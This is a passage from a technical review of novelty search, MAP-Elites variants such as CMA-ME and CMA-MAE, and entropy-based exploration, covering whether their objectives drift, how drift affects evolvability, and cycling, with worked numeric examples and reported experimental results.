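No fixed score of archives has the k = 1 novelty score as its marginal gain. Starting from an archive containing only 0, adding 3 and then 4 gives a total novelty of 3 + 1 = 4, while adding 4 and then 3 gives 4 + 1 = 5. Both orders produce the archive {0, 3, 4}, so a fixed score would have to give that archive two different values. The usual novelty score, with larger k, has the same problem. With k = 2 and an archive of 0 and 1, adding 3 and then 4 gives 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, while adding 4 and then 3 gives 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.

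The sum of distances to all stops passes the test, and its fixed score is the total distance between all pairs, one of Meyerson and Miikkulainen's two measures. The novelty score divides that sum by k, which doesn't affect the ranking of candidates at a given moment. A version of novelty search that compares each candidate with the entire archive therefore ranks candidates by a fixed archive score. That score is poor for exploration because it favours clumps at the edges. Four robots on a line from 0 to 10 have a total distance of 40 with two at each end, but only about 33 when evenly spaced. This may help explain why Gomes and colleagues got their worst results when they averaged over the whole population.

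The failure at k = 1 concerns the size of the rewards, but selection mostly uses their order. If only the order matters, novelty search with k = 1 has a fixed objective. It ranks archives of the same size by their shortest gap between neighbouring stops, with longer gaps ranked higher, breaking ties by the next shortest gap, and so on. The candidate with the highest novelty score always produces the best archive under this ranking. For example, with stops at 0 and 10, a candidate at 5 scores 5 and would leave gaps of 5 and 5, while a candidate at 13 scores 3 and would leave gaps of 3 and 10.

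To see why this always works, consider a candidate with score s. It either extends the line at one end by a gap of s, or splits a gap of at least 2s into two parts, the shorter of which is s. Either way, all gaps shorter than s stay as they were. A lower-scoring candidate therefore puts a shorter gap into an otherwise identical list of short gaps, and it loses the comparison. (In more dimensions, the same argument works with the links of the shortest tree that joins all the points in place of the gaps.)

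This rule puts packing first, in the sense of the definition, because the closest pair counts most. It is also compatible with the ranking reversal between the robots at 5 and −3, because both choices follow the same fixed preference among archives. But the result applies only when the archive is the entire reference set, loses no entries and takes in one solution at a time. The argument doesn't extend to the usual k of 10 or 15, or to reference sets that include a changing population.

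### Entropy as a fixed objective with a moving reward

Reinforcement learning has a case in which the fixed objective is known from the start and the moving reward follows from it. Suppose an agent spends each day in one of two rooms, A or B, and the aim is to divide its time as evenly as possible. A standard measure of evenness is entropy. If d(s) is the share of days in room s, the entropy is

H(d) = −[d(A) × log d(A) + d(B) × log d(B)]

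With natural logarithms, H is 0 if the agent always picks the same room and highest, about 0.693, if it picks each room on half the days. H depends on the whole pattern of visits, and its formula has no term for time or any earlier state of the search.

To raise H, the agent needs to know how quickly H would rise if it spent slightly more time in each room. This rate is the gradient of H, which for room s is −log d(s) − 1. The −1 is the same for both rooms, so the reward for a room is in effect −log d(s), which is higher for rooms the agent has rarely visited.

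| Share of days in A and B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.500 |

When the agent makes 0.9 of its visits to A and 0.1 to B, the reward strongly favours B. At an even split the reward favours neither, and if the agent overshoots to 0.2 and 0.8, the reward favours A. The ranking of single visits therefore reverses, which counts as objective drift under the definitions used for novelty search, but the ranking of whole patterns of visits never changes.

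Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, turned this into an algorithm. It keeps a mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the mixture visits each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the gradient of the objective at those frequencies.
3. Find a policy that is nearly the best for that reward.
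4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and shrink the other weights to make room.

In the two-room example, suppose the mixture starts with shares of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and η = 0.1. The best policy for the current reward is to go to B every day. Adding it to the mixture lowers A's share to 0.81, then 0.73, and after six rounds to 0.478. The reward is now higher for A, so the next policy goes to A every day and brings its share back to 0.53. From then on, the newest policy keeps switching between going to A every day and going to B every day, while the mixture stays close to an even split. A smaller η brings it closer.

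Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within any chosen error of the best possible score if the objective is concave (a mix of two patterns never scores below the average of their scores) and smooth. Entropy is concave, but it isn't smooth, because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches 0. They therefore add a small constant inside the logarithm, which makes the number of rounds their proof requires grow with the number of states. In preliminary experiments with three simulated control tasks, they used a related objective, closeness to uniform visits. Averaged over 20 runs, a four-legged robot reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew.

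*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some objectives of this type, no fixed reward has the same best solutions, so a fixed reward can't replace the moving one. Every fixed reward has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, whereas maximizing entropy can require a random mixture. In the two-room example, if a fixed reward is higher for one room, the best policy is always to pick that room. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, including never visiting B, so the even split is never the only best policy.

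Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner that chooses policies and an opponent that sets the rewards. They show that if both sides play well enough, the average of the learner's policies approaches the best solution. The objective here is fixed, and the reward changes because no single fixed reward can express it.

### How close is novelty search to maximising entropy?

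Reinforcement learning researchers already connect novelty with entropy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes novelty as a reward that falls as a state is visited more often and that encourages high entropy in the pattern of visits. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) classes methods that reward large nearest-neighbour distances as entropy methods, because a large distance indicates that past samples are sparse in that region. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026) uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate the entropy of a continuous distribution from samples.

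A short calculation shows the connection. Suppose the reference set has N points, the descriptor has D numbers, and the k-th nearest neighbour of x is at distance r. The volume within distance r of x is c × r^D, where c depends only on D. That volume holds k of the N points, so the density of the reference set near x is roughly k/(N × c × r^D). The entropy reward is the negative logarithm of the density:

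−log density ≈ D × log r + log(N × c/k)

The last term is the same for every candidate at a given moment, so ranking candidates by r gives the same order as ranking them by estimated entropy reward. With k = 1, r is exactly the novelty score. With larger k, the novelty score averages the distances to all k neighbours, which usually gives an order similar to that of r, but not always the same.

This makes entropy a good candidate for the fixed objective behind novelty search. It also fits the claim about uniform sampling, since the uniform distribution has the highest entropy on a bounded space. On an unbounded space, entropy has no maximum, so the search can keep raising it forever.

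The match is only approximate, partly because the density estimate is crude when there are few points. Replacing distances with their logarithms also doesn't fix the k = 1 counterexample, where the two orders still give different totals, log 3 + log 1 and log 4 + log 1. The density also depends on the archive's entry rule. Meyerson and Miikkulainen note that an archive that admits each solution with a fixed probability is a sample of the areas visited so far, which the entropy argument requires. An archive with an entry threshold rejects most solutions in crowded areas, so it makes visits look more even than they were.

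The proof for Hazan and colleagues' algorithm also relies on finding a nearly optimal policy for each new reward and keeping every past policy in the mixture, and novelty search does neither. The entropy argument explains which way the scores push the search, but it doesn't guarantee that entropy rises in every generation or reaches its maximum.

The moving scores are also a poor guide to whether the fixed objective is improving. In the two-room example, the reward for B falls from 2.303 to 0.693 as the entropy more than doubles. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that rescaling novelty scores within each batch of new solutions makes the problem worse. Rescaling magnifies the small differences between increasingly similar solutions, so the search can keep selecting solutions from every batch while total coverage shrinks. Only measuring the coverage or entropy of the whole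 collection directly shows whether the search is still making progress.

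## Does MAP-Elites drift as well?

The standard for entering a MAP-Elites cell also changes during a run, but less freely than the novelty score. Suppose two robots have the same height and weight, but one runs at 3 metres per second and the other at 2. They share a cell, and the rule compares only their speeds, so MAP-Elites ranks the faster robot higher in every generation, whatever else the grid holds. Only the speed a new robot must beat changes, and it rises with each new elite in the cell.

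MAP-Elites either adds a new robot to the grid or discards it, and never compares robots from different cells. As elites improve, it discards robots it would once have added, but the reverse can't happen, because only a faster robot can replace an elite. This rules out a strict ranking reversal, in which the algorithm would add a and discard b at one moment and do the opposite later. The effective objective of MAP-Elites therefore drifts in one direction only, whereas in novelty search the robots at 5 and −3 swapped ranks twice.

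Parent selection adds no drift in basic MAP-Elites, because every elite is equally likely to be chosen. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a variant that selects parents by a curiosity score, which rises when an elite's offspring enters the grid and falls when one fails to. The ranking of elites can therefore change as the regions around them fill up.

### The QD-score

The standard measure of a whole grid is the QD-score, the sum of the elites' fitness over all cells, with empty cells counted as 0. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, writes the change that a new solution x brings as

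Δ = f(x) − f(current elite of x's cell)

where f is fitness and the second term is 0 for an empty cell. If x enters the grid, the QD-score changes by exactly Δ.

Here is a grid of four cells with speed as fitness. The last two columns track two designs that the search hasn't tried yet. Robot a is tall and light and runs at 3.5, and robot b is short and heavy and runs at 1.8.

| New robot | Tall, light | Tall, heavy | Short, light | Short, heavy | QD-score | a would add | b would add |
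|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3.0 | empty | empty | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Short, heavy, 1.6 | 3.0 | empty | empty | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tall, heavy, 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | empty | 1.6 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tall, light, 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 | empty | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tall, light, 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 | empty | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The QD-score never falls. A new robot that fills an empty cell adds its fitness, which is at least 0. One that replaces an elite adds the difference between their fitnesses, which is positive, and one that is discarded adds nothing. Δ is therefore the amount a robot adds to a score whose definition stays fixed, yet the order of a and b by Δ reverses twice. Basic MAP-Elites doesn't use this order, since it accepts a gain of 0.1 just as it accepts a gain of 0.8, but other algorithms use it to guide the search.

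The proof needs three conditions. First, fitness can't be negative. In one experiment in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022), MAP-Elites searched for images of a celebrity's face that varied in age and hair length. It filled 4.48% of the cells, but a penalty made many fitness values negative, and the average QD-score was −936.96, lower than the 0 an empty grid would have scored.

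The usual remedy is to rescale fitness to a range of 0 to 100. Rescaling never changes the order within a cell, but it can change how much filling a new cell counts relative to improving an existing elite. If you add 10 to every speed in the table, the robot that opened the tall, heavy cell would add 10.7 instead of 0.7, while robot a would still add 0.5 at the start.

The second condition is a fixed grid. Some quality-diversity algorithms instead keep a list of solutions at least a minimum distance apart, and a fitter new solution can replace its nearest neighbour. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that such archives can erode. If the outermost robot stops at 10, a slightly faster one that stops at 9.5 may replace it, and a still faster one that stops at 9.1 may replace that. Each replacement raises fitness, but the archive loses its outer edge, and its QD-score measured on a fixed grid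 can fall.

The choice of measure also matters. The average fitness of the elites can fall even on a fixed grid. In the table, it drops from 2.3 to about 1.8 when the slow, tall, heavy robot is added.

### Lucky elites

The third condition is that tests are free of noise. If the same robot can score differently from one test to the next, a lucky test can put a worse robot in a cell. Suppose an elite's recorded score and true average are both 3.0, and a newcomer averages 2.5 but reaches 3.3 in its only test. The newcomer replaces the elite, and the recorded QD-score rises by 0.3 while the true one falls by 0.5.

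Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured how much lucky results distort the archive on four simulated tasks, with 10 runs per setting. They tested each final elite another 512 times, took the median results, and sorted the elites into a new grid, the corrected archive. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected archive "illusory" because an elite may sit in a cell that doesn't match its average behaviour. Of the methods Flageat and Cully compared, MAP-Elites consistently had the largest gap between recorded and corrected scores. On a two-legged walking task, even a baseline that only sampled random solutions ended with a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites keeps testing near-copies of its elites, which gives it many chances at a lucky result.

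One remedy, Archive-sampling, empties the grid every generation, re-evaluates each elite, and puts it back according to the running average of its results. Elites can then move to other cells or lose their places, so the recorded QD-score can fall, often because an earlier overestimate has been corrected. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot, Archive-sampling and a close variant beat all the other methods. On the other three tasks, Deep-Grid did best. It keeps several solutions per cell and lets a new solution replace any of them.

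### Ranking solutions by improvement

Basic MAP-Elites mutates its elites in random directions. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) replaces these random mutations with a directed search called CMA-ME. It builds on CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples a batch of solutions around a search point, ranks them, moves the point towards the best ones, and reshapes the region it samples from to favour directions that worked.

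CMA-ES ranks solutions by fitness, while the main version of CMA-ME ranks them by how they improve the grid. Solutions that reached an empty cell come first, ordered by fitness, followed by solutions that beat an elite, ordered by how much they beat it. If no solution in the batch did either, the search restarts from a random elite.

This order differs slightly from the order of gains in the QD-score, since a slow robot in a new cell outranks one that beats an elite by a wide margin. The two orders match exactly if you first add a very large constant K to every fitness value, because filling a cell then adds K plus the fitness, while beating an elite adds only the margin, since K cancels. CMA-ME therefore has a fixed archive-level objective, even though its ranking of individual solutions can reverse, as the table shows for a and b.

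Fontaine and colleagues tested it on Hearthstone, a card game, by evolving small neural networks to play one difficult deck. The descriptor was average hand size and game length. They ran each method five times, with 50,000 networks per run.

| Method | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.49% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.23% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.87% | 63,396 |

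Ranking by improvement can also pull the search away from good regions too early. In an example from Fontaine and Nikolaidis, a cell's elite has fitness 0.3. A new solution with fitness 99 improves the cell by 98.7, so the search moves towards it. If the next solution in the same cell has fitness 100, it improves the cell by only 1, and the search probably turns elsewhere, though 100 is the best result so far. They call improvement a "non-stationary" objective and suggest that on coarse grids it changes too quickly for CMA-ES to adapt.

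### A threshold that moves more slowly

Their solution, CMA-MAE, separates the bar for a cell from the fitness of its elite. Each cell has an acceptance threshold t, which starts at a chosen minimum. A new solution x enters if f(x) > t, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards its fitness:

t ← (1 − α) × t + α × f(x)

The archive learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The search ranks solutions by f(x) − t, using the threshold from before the update. With α = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, three solutions arriving in one cell have these effects:

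| Fitness of new solution | Threshold before | Improvement | Threshold after | Improvement if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | 80 | −10 |

The third solution replaces a better one in the cell, so the QD-score of this grid falls by 10. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out that an implementation must therefore store the best solutions separately. The QD-score of that record can't fall.

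At α = 0 the thresholds never move, so CMA-MAE ranks solutions by fitness. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that it is then the same as CMA-ES, provided CMA-ES restarts from archived solutions. The objective doesn't drift, and the archive only supplies places to restart. At α = 1 with a very low starting threshold, CMA-MAE is equivalent to CMA-ME, apart from some details of restarting and selection. At values in between, the search stays in a good region longer than at α = 1 before its improvement scores there run out.

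Improvement is measured against a moving threshold, but the update rule also implies a fixed score, the sum of all thresholds. Each accepted solution raises its cell's threshold by α × (f(x) − t), which is α times its improvement. So for any α above 0, ranking accepted solutions by improvement is the same as ranking them by how much they would raise this sum. The sum never falls, but for α below 1 it depends on the order in which solutions arrive as well as on which ones arrive. With α = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0, fitness 80 followed by 100 leaves the threshold at 70, while 100 followed by 80 leaves it at 65.

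Thresholds are most useful when fitness is flat, meaning that every solution has the same fitness C. CMA-ME then gets one signal from each cell, when it first fills it, and nothing afterwards. In CMA-MAE, with a starting threshold m below C, the improvement available in a cell that has already taken k solutions is

(C − m) × (1 − α)^k

With C = 100, m = 0 and α = 0.5, a new solution scores 100 in an unvisited cell, 50 in a cell with one earlier visit and 12.5 in a cell with three. Less visited cells always rank higher, and CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so even with a small α the search moves towards those cells, much as it would under a novelty or entropy reward. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for flat fitness, and conjecture that it also happens when fitness is not flat, once the thresholds are close to the best fitness possible in their cells.

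In their experiments, the algorithms had 10,000 iterations to fill a grid of 100 by 100 cells. In two of the tasks, a solution is a list of 100 numbers, and its descriptor consists of the sums of the first 50 and the last 50, with a limit on how much each number can contribute. Fitness is closeness to a fixed point in one of these tasks and constant over the allowed range in the other. In the third task, a robot arm with 100 joints must reach as many positions as possible while keeping its joint angles similar. The table gives QD-scores divided by the number of cells, averaged over 20 runs.

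| Method | Fixed point | Flat | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MAE, α = 0 | 5.82 | 19.49 | 65.91 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.001 | 62.65 | 77.60 | 78.63 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.01 | 64.86 | 79.27 | 79.03 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 0.1 | 60.42 | 83.21 | 78.74 |
| CMA-MAE, α = 1 | 37.01 | 34.00 | 75.94 |
| MAP-Elites | 41.64 | 47.07 | 71.40 |

The search with a stationary objective, α = 0, did worst on every task. The version whose objective moved fastest, α = 1, also did poorly on the first two tasks, where it did worse than basic MAP-Elites. Between these extremes, a hundredfold change in α made little difference.

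The objective also moves more slowly on a finer grid. A grid with four times as many cells spreads the same solutions over four times as many thresholds, so each threshold moves less often. Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive a correction that changes α from 0.01 on a 100 by 100 grid to 0.0394 on a 200 by 200 grid. With this correction, CMA-MAE's results stayed about the same across 25 grid sizes, while CMA-ME's got worse as the cells got larger.

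### Competition without a grid

Meyerson and Miikkulainen proposed behaviour domination, which keeps comparisons fixed without cells. One solution dominates another if its lead in fitness is at least as large as the distance between their descriptors. A robot that stops at 5 with fitness 9 dominates one that stops at 7 with fitness 4, because the lead is 5 and the distance is 2. It doesn't dominate a robot that stops at 20 with fitness 4, because the lead is still 5 but the distance is 15. No third robot can change either result. MAP-Elites is the special case in which the distance is 0 within a cell and infinite between cells.

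Domination is also transitive, meaning that if a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c. So as long as the algorithm keeps every undominated solution, a dominated one can never regain its place, as in MAP-Elites. Novelty search with local competition has no such stable order because its novelty scores change with the population.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen built an algorithm on this rule, with a weight w that sets how much distance counts against fitness. They tested it on an artificial problem where progress requires keeping two different solutions and combining them. Over 10 runs, its best solution averaged a fitness of 22.41, against 6.49 for novelty search and 6.02 for novelty search with local competition. When they stretched one axis of the descriptor a hundred times further, the average with a fixed w dropped to 9.57. A version that reset w in every generation reached 15.68,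 although changing w can undo the guarantee that comparisons stay fixed.

Dominated Novelty Search gives up that guarantee. In this algorithm, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced, a solution's score is its average distance to the k nearest solutions that are fitter than it is. The fittest solution gets an infinite score, and the N highest scores survive. With k = 1, take three robots:

- Robot a stops at 0 and has fitness 5, so its score is infinite.
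- Robot b stops at 4 and has fitness 3, so its score is 4.
- Robot c stops at 10 and has fitness 1, so its score is 6.

If a robot with fitness 2 arrives at 9, c's score falls to 1, below b's. If another with fitness 4 then arrives at 3.5, b's score falls to 0.5 and c is ahead again. This is the same two-way drift as in novelty search, except that only fitter newcomers can lower a solution's score. Without noise, the best fitness in the population still can't fall, because the fittest solution always survives.

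The drift did no visible harm in the tests. Over 10 runs per task, Dominated Novelty Search had significantly higher QD-scores and coverage than MAP-Elites on a two-legged walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, and about the same on the four-legged robot without obstacles. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the gains to the fact that a MAP-Elites grid reserves room for cells that can't be reached, while a population that adapts to the space does not. They scored every method on a separate, randomly placed grid so that MAP-Elites wouldn't benefit from being scored on its own cells.

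A fixed archive-level objective doesn't require a grid either. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) let each solution assign a value to every point of the descriptor space, equal to its fitness at its own descriptor and falling with distance. Each point keeps the highest value assigned to it, and the Soft QD Score is the total of these values over the space. They prove that adding or improving a solution never lowers this score, and that the score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a fine grid, up to a constant factor, as the distance over which the values fall off shrinks to zero. They also prove that adding a given solution never raises the score of a larger collection by more than it raises the score of a smaller one contained in it.

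The SQUAD algorithm adjusts a whole population at once to raise an approximation of this score. The approximation is the sum of all fitness values minus a penalty for each pair of solutions with similar descriptors. This objective stays fixed, but the direction in which it pushes any one solution changes as the others move. Because the penalty grows with the fitness of both solutions in a pair, poor solutions can first improve side by side and spread apart as they get better.

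## What does the moving score do to the search?

The drift in novelty scores affects which solutions the search produces, and the best-studied effect is on evolvability, a solution's capacity to produce varied offspring. If mutated copies of one maze robot all stop near where their parent stopped, while copies of another stop all over the maze, the second robot is more evolvable. A population of such robots will probably adapt faster if the task changes. Measuring evolvability takes thousands of offspring per solution, so researchers would like it to arise as a by-product of selecting for a score that takes less computation.

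Earlier work had shown that evolvable lineages spread by themselves when space is unlimited, because they reach more unoccupied areas than other lineages do. But a maze and the reach of a robot arm are both limited, so Doncieux and colleagues tested whether novelty search still favours evolvability once it has reached every part of a limited space and, if so, whether the changing reference set is the reason.

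### Five searches on three tasks

The first task was a toy problem in which a formula turns a genome of two numbers into a behaviour between −5 and 5. Many genomes give the same behaviour, but mutation moves some of them much further than others. The second task was the hard maze, with the robot's final position as the descriptor. In the third, a two-jointed arm pushed a ball around a square arena, and the descriptor was the ball's final position.

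Doncieux and colleagues ran five searches on each task for 1,000 generations, with 100 runs per search on the toy problem and 20 on the other two.

| Search | Solutions it keeps | Evolvability during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search, archiving the most novel offspring | The most novel | Rises and stays high |
| Novelty search, archiving random offspring | The most novel | Rises and stays high |
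| Distance to explored area | Those furthest outside the region already explored | Sometimes rises, then falls |
| Fitness | Those that do best at the task | Fluctuates at a lower level |
| Random | Any | Fluctuates at a lower level |

To measure evolvability, they divided the descriptor space into 50 cells for the toy problem and 2,500 for the other tasks. They then generated 1,000 extra offspring from each member of the population on the toy problem and 5,000 on the other tasks, and recorded which cell each one landed in. These offspring took no part in the search. Reachability is the share of cells that at least one offspring reached. Uniformity is how evenly the offspring spread over the cells they reached, where 1 is perfectly even. A solution whose offspring all land in one cell also has a uniformity of 1, so the two measures need to be read together.

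Doncieux and colleagues calculated both measures for the offspring of single solutions and for the pooled offspring of the whole population. Under novelty search, the pooled offspring soon reached every cell they could, though no single parent's offspring did. Novelty search did better than the other three searches on nearly every comparison, but pooled reachability on the toy problem didn't differ significantly.

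The search that rewards distance from the explored area also has a score that moves at first. As the explored area grows, places that used to lie outside it end up inside and lose their value. Once the area reaches the borders, it can't grow any more, and the ranking stops changing. From then on, the search favours solutions whose offspring stay near the border, and evolvability falls.

### Freezing the reference set

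To test whether the moving score causes the high evolvability, Doncieux and colleagues took the version of novelty search that archives random offspring and stopped its scores from moving:

1. Run the search normally for a fixed number of generations, and save the reference set, which consists of the archive and the population.
2. Replace the entire population with random genomes.
3. In the control runs, continue as before, so that new solutions keep changing the reference set. In the frozen runs, score every solution against the saved set alone, without updating the archive or comparing solutions with the new population.

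They did this on the hard maze and the robot arm but not on the toy problem, where even random selection produced a population whose offspring reached every reachable cell.

Both measures dropped sharply after the restart, since random genomes aren't especially evolvable, and they recovered only in the control runs. The scoring formula, task and mutation method were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference must come from the reference set.

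This is good evidence that the drift matters, but the frozen runs differed from the control runs in two ways. The archive stopped growing, and solutions no longer lost points for resembling others in the current population. The second change alone could let the population gather in one spot. Since novelty search without an archive can solve mazes about as well as novelty search with one, removing the comparison with the current population may account for much of the effect. A third set of runs that froze the archive but still compared solutions with the current population would help separate the two causes.

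### Why a moving score might favour mobile lineages

Doncieux and colleagues think that novelty search favours lineages that can move a long way in few generations. The formula doesn't directly reward this ability.

Suppose robots can stop anywhere from 0 to 20, k is 1, and the reference set holds stops at 0, 2 and 3. If the set is frozen, the best place to stop is 20, with a score of 17. Once a robot gets there, no offspring can do better, so the safest parents are those whose offspring also stop near 20. With a live reference set, the score at 20 drops to 0 as soon as the archive holds a robot that stopped there, and the best place becomes 11.5, with a score of 8.5. A parent at 20 whose mutants move by at most 1 can get no farther than 19, which scores 1, while a parent whose mutants move by 8 can produce one at 12, which scores 8 and survives. Each new archive entry lowers the scores around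 it in the same way, which again favors parents whose offspring can move away.

The age of survivors and their behavioral distance from their parents also fit this account. Under novelty search, survivors were young and behaved very differently from their parents, even after the search had reached the whole space. Under fitness selection, survivors grew old and stayed close to their parents once the search had found the goal. Random selection also replaced its population often, but the new solutions were close to their parents, so rapid turnover alone doesn't explain the movement. Novelty search produced longer moves when it archived the most novel offspring than when it archived random ones. This makes sense, because a novel solution loses its score once it enters the archive.

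The argument is weakest where it infers evolvability from mobility. A parent at 0 whose offspring all stop at 10 is mobile, but its offspring are all alike. Gašperov and Đurasević call such solutions "dissimila" in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023), and suspect that these solutions mislead novelty search much as a dead end misleads a fitness-based search.

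Gašperov and Đurasević also partly tested the main claim, using a simulated robot arm that moves a block, with the block's final position as the descriptor. In each generation, a single parent had 30 offspring, and the next parent came from the most novel of them. The stricter the selection, the further apart the offspring's behaviours were after 50 generations (rank correlation 0.71). When they picked the next parent at random, evolvability declined. Removing the archive made no significant difference, but they still compared siblings with one another in these runs, so the scores still moved. The experiment supports a link between novelty selection and evolvability but doesn't isolate the effect of the drift.

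The drift may also affect which mutation rates work best. With NEAT, Gomes and colleagues found that the best rates were 0.1 to 0.6 for novelty search and 0.25 to 0.8 for fitness-based search, and that higher rates made novelty search explore less evenly. They suggest that novelty search can work with small mutations because its moving objective keeps the population from getting stuck. They didn't test this explanation, and with a simpler genetic algorithm the best range was the same for both kinds of search.

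No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the frozen-reference test. The closest recent work, *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), studies Dominated Novelty Search, which ranks the whole population again in every generation, so a newcomer can cause a solution to lose its place long after it entered. On all three tasks, parents with short ancestries were more likely to have offspring that entered the population, while parents with long ancestries were more likely to have offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. But on a four-legged robot, favouring parents with long ancestries gave no better results than choosing parents at random, and favouring those with short ancestries did equally well.

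### Evidence that novelty search doesn't help

Other studies found that novelty search has little or no advantage in evolvability. In *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), novelty search produced more evolvable robots than fitness-based search in a maze task. It did not do so in a walking task, though it still performed better there. Walking depends on delicate balance, so most mutations make the robot fall.

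Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, tested evolvability by changing the task. They evolved robots on fairly easy mazes, using either novelty or fitness. When a robot solved its maze, they switched to a harder one and let evolution continue. Populations from novelty search were less evolvable than those from fitness. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, got a contrasting result when they put networks that had solved the hard maze under novelty search into a new maze and measured how well they explored it.

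Doncieux and colleagues reply that their explanation requires offspring that can get from one novel area to another. Shorten and Nitschke used mazes with narrow corridors and a population of only 25. If most offspring crash into a wall near the start, selection has few mobile lineages to favour. Novelty search also replaces its solutions quickly, so a fragile solution may disappear before it produces a useful descendant. Under fitness selection, a good solution stays until a better one appears, as it does within a MAP-Elites cell. The reply is plausible, but Doncieux and colleagues didn't test it, for example by running Shorten and Nitschke's mazes with a larger population.

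The studies also measured different kinds of evolvability. Shorten and Nitschke measured the ability to meet a particular new challenge, while Doncieux and colleagues measured the potential to produce varied offspring. Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016) divide definitions of evolvability into these two families in *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability*. They prefer the second and recommend measuring it for whole populations. In their example, a hopping robot produces many kinds of hop and a walking robot many kinds of walk, so a population that holds both has more potential than either robot alone.

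Varied offspring aren't always useful. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026) compared robots whose genomes specify them directly with robots that develop over time. Development raised the median diversity of a robot's mutants from 1.12 to 1.54 but lowered the share that were viable from 0.91 to 0.65. The experiment didn't involve novelty search, but the same trade-off could occur there. Reachability counts a robot that wanders aimlessly into a new cell the same as one that steers there, so a population can score well on it and still adapt slowly to a harder maze.

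### Cycling and backtracking

If novelty depends only on the current population, the search can return repeatedly to places it has already visited, which is called cycling. If all robots are at the left end of a corridor, the right end is novel. Once they have moved to the right end, the left end is novel again. Lehman and Stanley share the usual view that the archive prevents cycling. A permanent archive keeps the robots' stopping points at both ends, so the middle becomes the most novel place instead.

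Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux argue in their paper on the spiral that this view is incomplete. An archive discourages the search from returning to places it has just visited, but over longer periods it can send the search back to old ones. They consider this backtracking often useful, because reaching some areas may depend on rare mutations. If one mutant in a thousand gets through a gap, a visit that produces 100 offspring near the gap has about a 10% chance of success, and five such visits together have about a 39% chance.

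Backtracking can also correct a bias in the search. Mutations on the spiral lean outward, and straight-line distance makes the inner turns seem more crowded than they are. With a large archive, the drift sent the population back inward, which compensated for both without any change to the distance measure or the mutation rule. The smaller archives failed because they couldn't push the population through a full inward phase.

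Dividing the archive into grid cells didn't help. When parents came only from the population, the search couldn't go back. When parents came from the grid, as in MAP-Elites, progress depended on picking one particular cell, which happened too rarely. Salehi and colleagues note that the spiral, with its single path, may exaggerate this problem.

Cycling also occurs in quality-diversity algorithms. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) extends CMA-MAE to tasks with several fitness measures, so each cell holds a set of solutions that represent different trade-offs. When the set has a size limit, the search can get stuck adding and dropping the same solution. A rule detects this loop and restarts the search elsewhere. The rule is unnecessary without the size limit, but the version without a limit did slightly, though not significantly, worse on one simple task.

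### Estimating novelty without an archive

An archive takes longer to search as it grows, so designers usually limit its size, but then behaviours the search has already found can count as new again. BR-NS replaces the archive with two neural networks that take a behaviour descriptor as input. The first has fixed random weights. The search trains the second to reproduce the first one's output for every descriptor it encounters. The novelty of a new solution is the difference between the two outputs for its descriptor. This difference tends to be small for descriptors similar to those the second network was trained on, and large for others.

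The score still drifts because the second network's weights change, even though the formula stays the same. Those weights are the only record of the past, since the algorithm throws away its training examples after each generation. In their later paper on the spiral, Salehi and colleagues warn that a network trained this way can forget what it learned earlier, in which case old behaviours would count as novel again.

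To detect cycling, they track the average novelty of one generation's population as later generations would score it, and calculate two numbers:

- η is the average of these later scores, each divided by the score the population had in its own generation. It should be below 1.
- κ is how many times the score rises clearly above its lowest point afterwards. It should be close to 0.

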